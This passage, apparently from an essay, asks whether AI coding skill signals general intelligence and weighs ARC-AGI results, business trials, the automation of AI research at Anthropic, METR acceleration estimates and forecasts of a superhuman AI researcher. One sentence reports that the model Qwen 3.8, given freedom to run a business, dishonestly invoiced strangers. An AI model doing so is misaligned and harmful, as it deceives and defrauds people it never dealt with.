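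They could reply that a game with fixed rules, like a mathematical proof, isn't a complex system in their sense. That would save the main thesis, but they would have to give up the prediction as they wrote it. It would also make the business trials, where the models did badly, the better test. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expected something like this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

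A failure over three days doesn't show that success is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith concede the general point when they write that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't prove it impossible. The evidence supports Marcus's modest claim far better than their universal one.

### Is setting goals a matter of intelligence?

Defenders of the proxy argument can reply that the objection confuses ability with motivation. David Hume argued that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. An engineer who builds whatever the client orders isn't less intelligent than one who starts a company. If AI agents seldom set their own goals, that may be because developers train them to follow instructions, and most customers prefer it. ezyang similarly argues that users may never ask an agent to act like a senior engineer,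 even if it could, because someone who asked for a small change would be startled if the agent began asking about the company's priorities for the next six months.

In the business trials, for example, Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which presumably closed off some ways of reaching customers. A clever human founder who did the same wouldn't sell much either. Astra's lack of orders is therefore partly evidence about the limits it followed, and weaker evidence about its ability.

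The reply is convincing for ultimate goals. Whether the calendar company should aim for profit, a pleasant workplace or better-run hospitals depends on what its owners value, so no answer could be scored as correct on an intelligence test. It would also be reckless to make an AI choose its own ultimate goals just to show that it can.

But most goals at work are means to something else. Qwen 3.8 had an ultimate goal, a computer and complete freedom to pursue that goal, and it decided to invoice strangers, which was dishonest and brought in no money. Choosing a product that people will pay for, or seeing in time that the hospital plan has failed, takes knowledge and judgement, and an owner can reasonably describe someone who does this well as intelligent.

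This matters most for the claim that practice on code teaches general ability. During training on coding tasks, an agent that didn't build a feature because it judged the feature not worth building would fail the tests and get no reward, even if it was right. Rewarding the agent for the success of the whole product would train this missing judgement, but each attempt might take a year and use up real customers. Training would then lose the quick and cheap feedback that made software attractive.

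## Could an AI that masters software build the abilities it lacks?

A model that can't count the rings in a picture might still write a program that counts them, and one that is bad at running a shop might help researchers train another model that is good at it. Either result would support the instrument claim, that software matters because an AI can use it to produce other abilities.

### Writing a program instead of an answer

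ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of Chollet's puzzles, is a convenient test because a model can attempt it with or without code. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep only the largest shape and paint it the colour of the smallest. A model that answers directly writes out the new grid cell by cell and has little way of checking it. If it writes the rule as a Python function, it can run the function on the example pairs, whose answers it already has. If the function gets one wrong, the rule needs revising. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, the programmer Jeremy Berman, who once held the record on the first edition of the puzzles, gives this reason for using programs.

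*Solving ARC AGI 2 with interleaved thinking and stateful IPython REPL* (steinsgate, February 2026) measured the difference by giving models a Python interpreter that keeps earlier results. GPT-5.2's score rose from 59.81% to 73.36%, which removed a third of its failures. GPT OSS 120B, a much weaker open model from OpenAI, went from 6.11% to 26.38%. The models could also reason between runs, so some of the gain may come from extra thinking.

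Two companies report similar gains from their own tools. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports improvements of 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method that doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models and reached 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Programs don't help much if the model can't think of a nearly correct rule. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes how two people worked for three months and ended with a score of 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2. Python also isn't always the best language for a rule. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes taking the record a second time by replacing the Python programs with instructions in plain English. A rule such as "finish the picture behind the red square" is easier to express in English than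 in Python.

A model can hand a problem to a program only if it can state the problem exactly and the computer has the necessary information. California's overtime rules meet both conditions once someone has looked them up. The calendar company's choice between offices and hospitals doesn't meet both, because the answer from any spreadsheet a model wrote for it would depend on someone's guesses about hospitals.

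Other problems are hard to solve with conventional software because nobody can write down the rules. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for recognizing objects in photographs, with poor results. They did much better with programs that learn from labelled examples. A model that writes a learning program and finds examples for it is doing AI research, which is the more ambitious way to produce a missing ability.

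### From writing code to building better models

Much AI research is repetitive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes people adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs. Suppose a company wants its model to count objects in pictures reliably. The work has roughly four steps, and each could stall for a different reason:

| Step | In this example | What could hold it up |
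|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Changing the part of the model that reads images | People have to review the changes |
| Running experiments | Training dozens of small models | Too few chips |
| Choosing experiments | Picking the 12 best ideas out of 100 | Poor judgement, or small tests that mislead |
| Finding better methods | Getting an idea to work in a full-sized model | Good ideas run out, or the data doesn't exist |

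AI has progressed furthest in writing code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do.

The figure is also a poor measure of speed. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated in 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that Anthropic's typical engineer added each day grew eightfold, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, according to The State of AI. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff, the median estimate was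 that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

Kwa argues, much as Brooks does, that if researchers spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, instant coding can at most double their output. Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind. The Decoder reports that people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Models have also become good at running experiments that someone else designed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later.

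Choosing experiments is harder to measure. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even if Claude always agreed with the researchers, it would only be as good as they are at choosing the next step.

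### What "leading" 26% of the research means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, tries to cover all these steps with one index. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works alone. At level 4, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work had reached level 5. If an engineer designs an experiment and Claude writes all the code for it, the code counts towards the 90% figure in the stock-market filing, but Claude hasn't led the work.

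To calculate the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model may well misjudge how much supervision its own work received. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the trend. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning getting AI to improve AI.

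The rise since February is probably too large for rating errors to explain, but the 26% may consist mostly of the easier tasks. If so, the remaining 74% will take longer to automate than the trend suggests.

### Has the research become faster?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

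The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Outsiders can't check much of this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts.

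The estimate applies to well-defined tasks. A company could double its progress on those without getting any closer to a model that can run a shop, so METR's result supports only part of the instrument claim. AI is helping to build better AI, but as far as anyone has measured, the improvement is mainly in the kind of work AI already did well.

### How much can faster researchers do without more chips?

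Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt for how the two combine:

rate of software progress = constant × (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as fast and the company buys no more chips, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If the company also has ten times the chips, progress becomes ten times as fast.

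Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the speed of progress to the speed of the researchers. Better models come from larger training runs as well as better software, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and computing power matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to achieve this. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

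Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and counting the chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The dispute is partly about how to count the chips, since Anthropic might not have bought them if AI hadn't sped up its researchers. But a company that can't get more chips, like Poolside before its deal with Nvidia, would gain much less from the same AI.

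Automated researchers might find ways to need fewer chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and could continue to. Greenblatt's formula already assumes that clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, having ten times as many ideas won't increase the number that can be tested on the same chips.

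### "The Goodhart Singularity"

Even unlimited chips might not give an AI the abilities it lacks. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. Reed expects an AI that improves itself against its own tests to look more and more intelligent without becoming much more useful outside the laboratory, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

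The argument assumes that models become good at what they practise. For most work, AI companies have text about the job but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

An automated researcher might try to overcome the shortage with a method that learns from fewer examples. Reed replies that such a method doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Simulated practice is also difficult, because the AI must know what success looks like before it can tell whether the practice worked. Reed cites the finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests.

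Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, even hospitals don't know what they will pay for rota software that isn't on sale yet. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and concludes that AI will have to do real jobs in real markets to become good at them. Reed still expects superintelligence, but by a slower route than development inside a sealed data centre.

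The premise about practice is too strong. Reed wrote in May that there was no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning teaches general skills, but Surge AI's studies have since found that training on office work improves coding. GPT-6 Astra has also nearly completed ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. However, both results come from work on a computer, and the games signal when a player has won.

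Reed's argument about missing data is stronger. Excellent coding models earned almost nothing in the business trials, as we would expect if it is right. Poolside's founders make a related point when they call curing cancer "experiment bound". If patients must take a drug for 18 months before doctors can see whether it works, a research team that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait 18 months, though it might speed up the work a good deal by choosing better drugs and needing fewer trials.

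However, AI companies already sell their models to businesses and can pay customers for records of how the work went. Reed's argument allows for this, so it is mainly about speed.

### The case for a quick arrival

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects research to be automated soon and the other abilities to follow quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks, including all white-collar work, before 2028.

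They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only the versions that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast implied less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report. The group therefore has good reason to expect faster progress, but also reason to distrust its model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

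Reed could accept the 2027 date for automated research and still reject the rest of the forecast. A superhuman AI researcher is a specialist, and the dispute is about how soon it could build an AI that also beats the best lawyers and managers. Human learning is some evidence that this could happen quickly. A new shop manager learns the job in a few years from far less data than a language model needs, so at least one efficient way of learning exists, and a superhuman researcher might find another.

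Reed answers that the researcher would need varied real problems to tell which way of learning was best. Software, mathematics and games are varied, but they all give quick, clear feedback. A method that learns well from test results may learn badly from a shop's accounts, where a good month can be due to the weather. Nobody has tested this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

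Reed credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with an early version of the argument that AI must spread through the economy before it can become superintelligent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel has moved towards the shorter forecasts and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Why a poor measure could still be a useful tool

The engineers who built AlphaGo couldn't have beaten the world champion at Go themselves. Testing them on the game would have revealed almost nothing about how well their program would play. A coding model could likewise help build a system with abilities that the model itself lacks and that its own test scores don't reflect.

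A model's coding score can be a poor guide to its current legal skill and still indicate what its developer could build next. Suppose company A's model scores 90% on coding and 40% on legal work, while company B's scores 80% and 60%. A law firm that chose by coding score would buy the model that is worse at legal work. But company A might use its model's stronger coding ability to help train a new legal model, with contracts and corrections bought from lawyers, and reach 75% on legal work within a year.

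Coding scores only partly show how useful a model is for building other AI systems, because they don't measure how well it chooses experiments or account for the supply of chips and data. Better evidence would be faster progress in fields where AI is still weak, such as running a shop or folding shirts, as AI does more of the research. This evidence would be convincing only if companies didn't increase their spending on data for those fields to match, since the extra data might then explain the progress.
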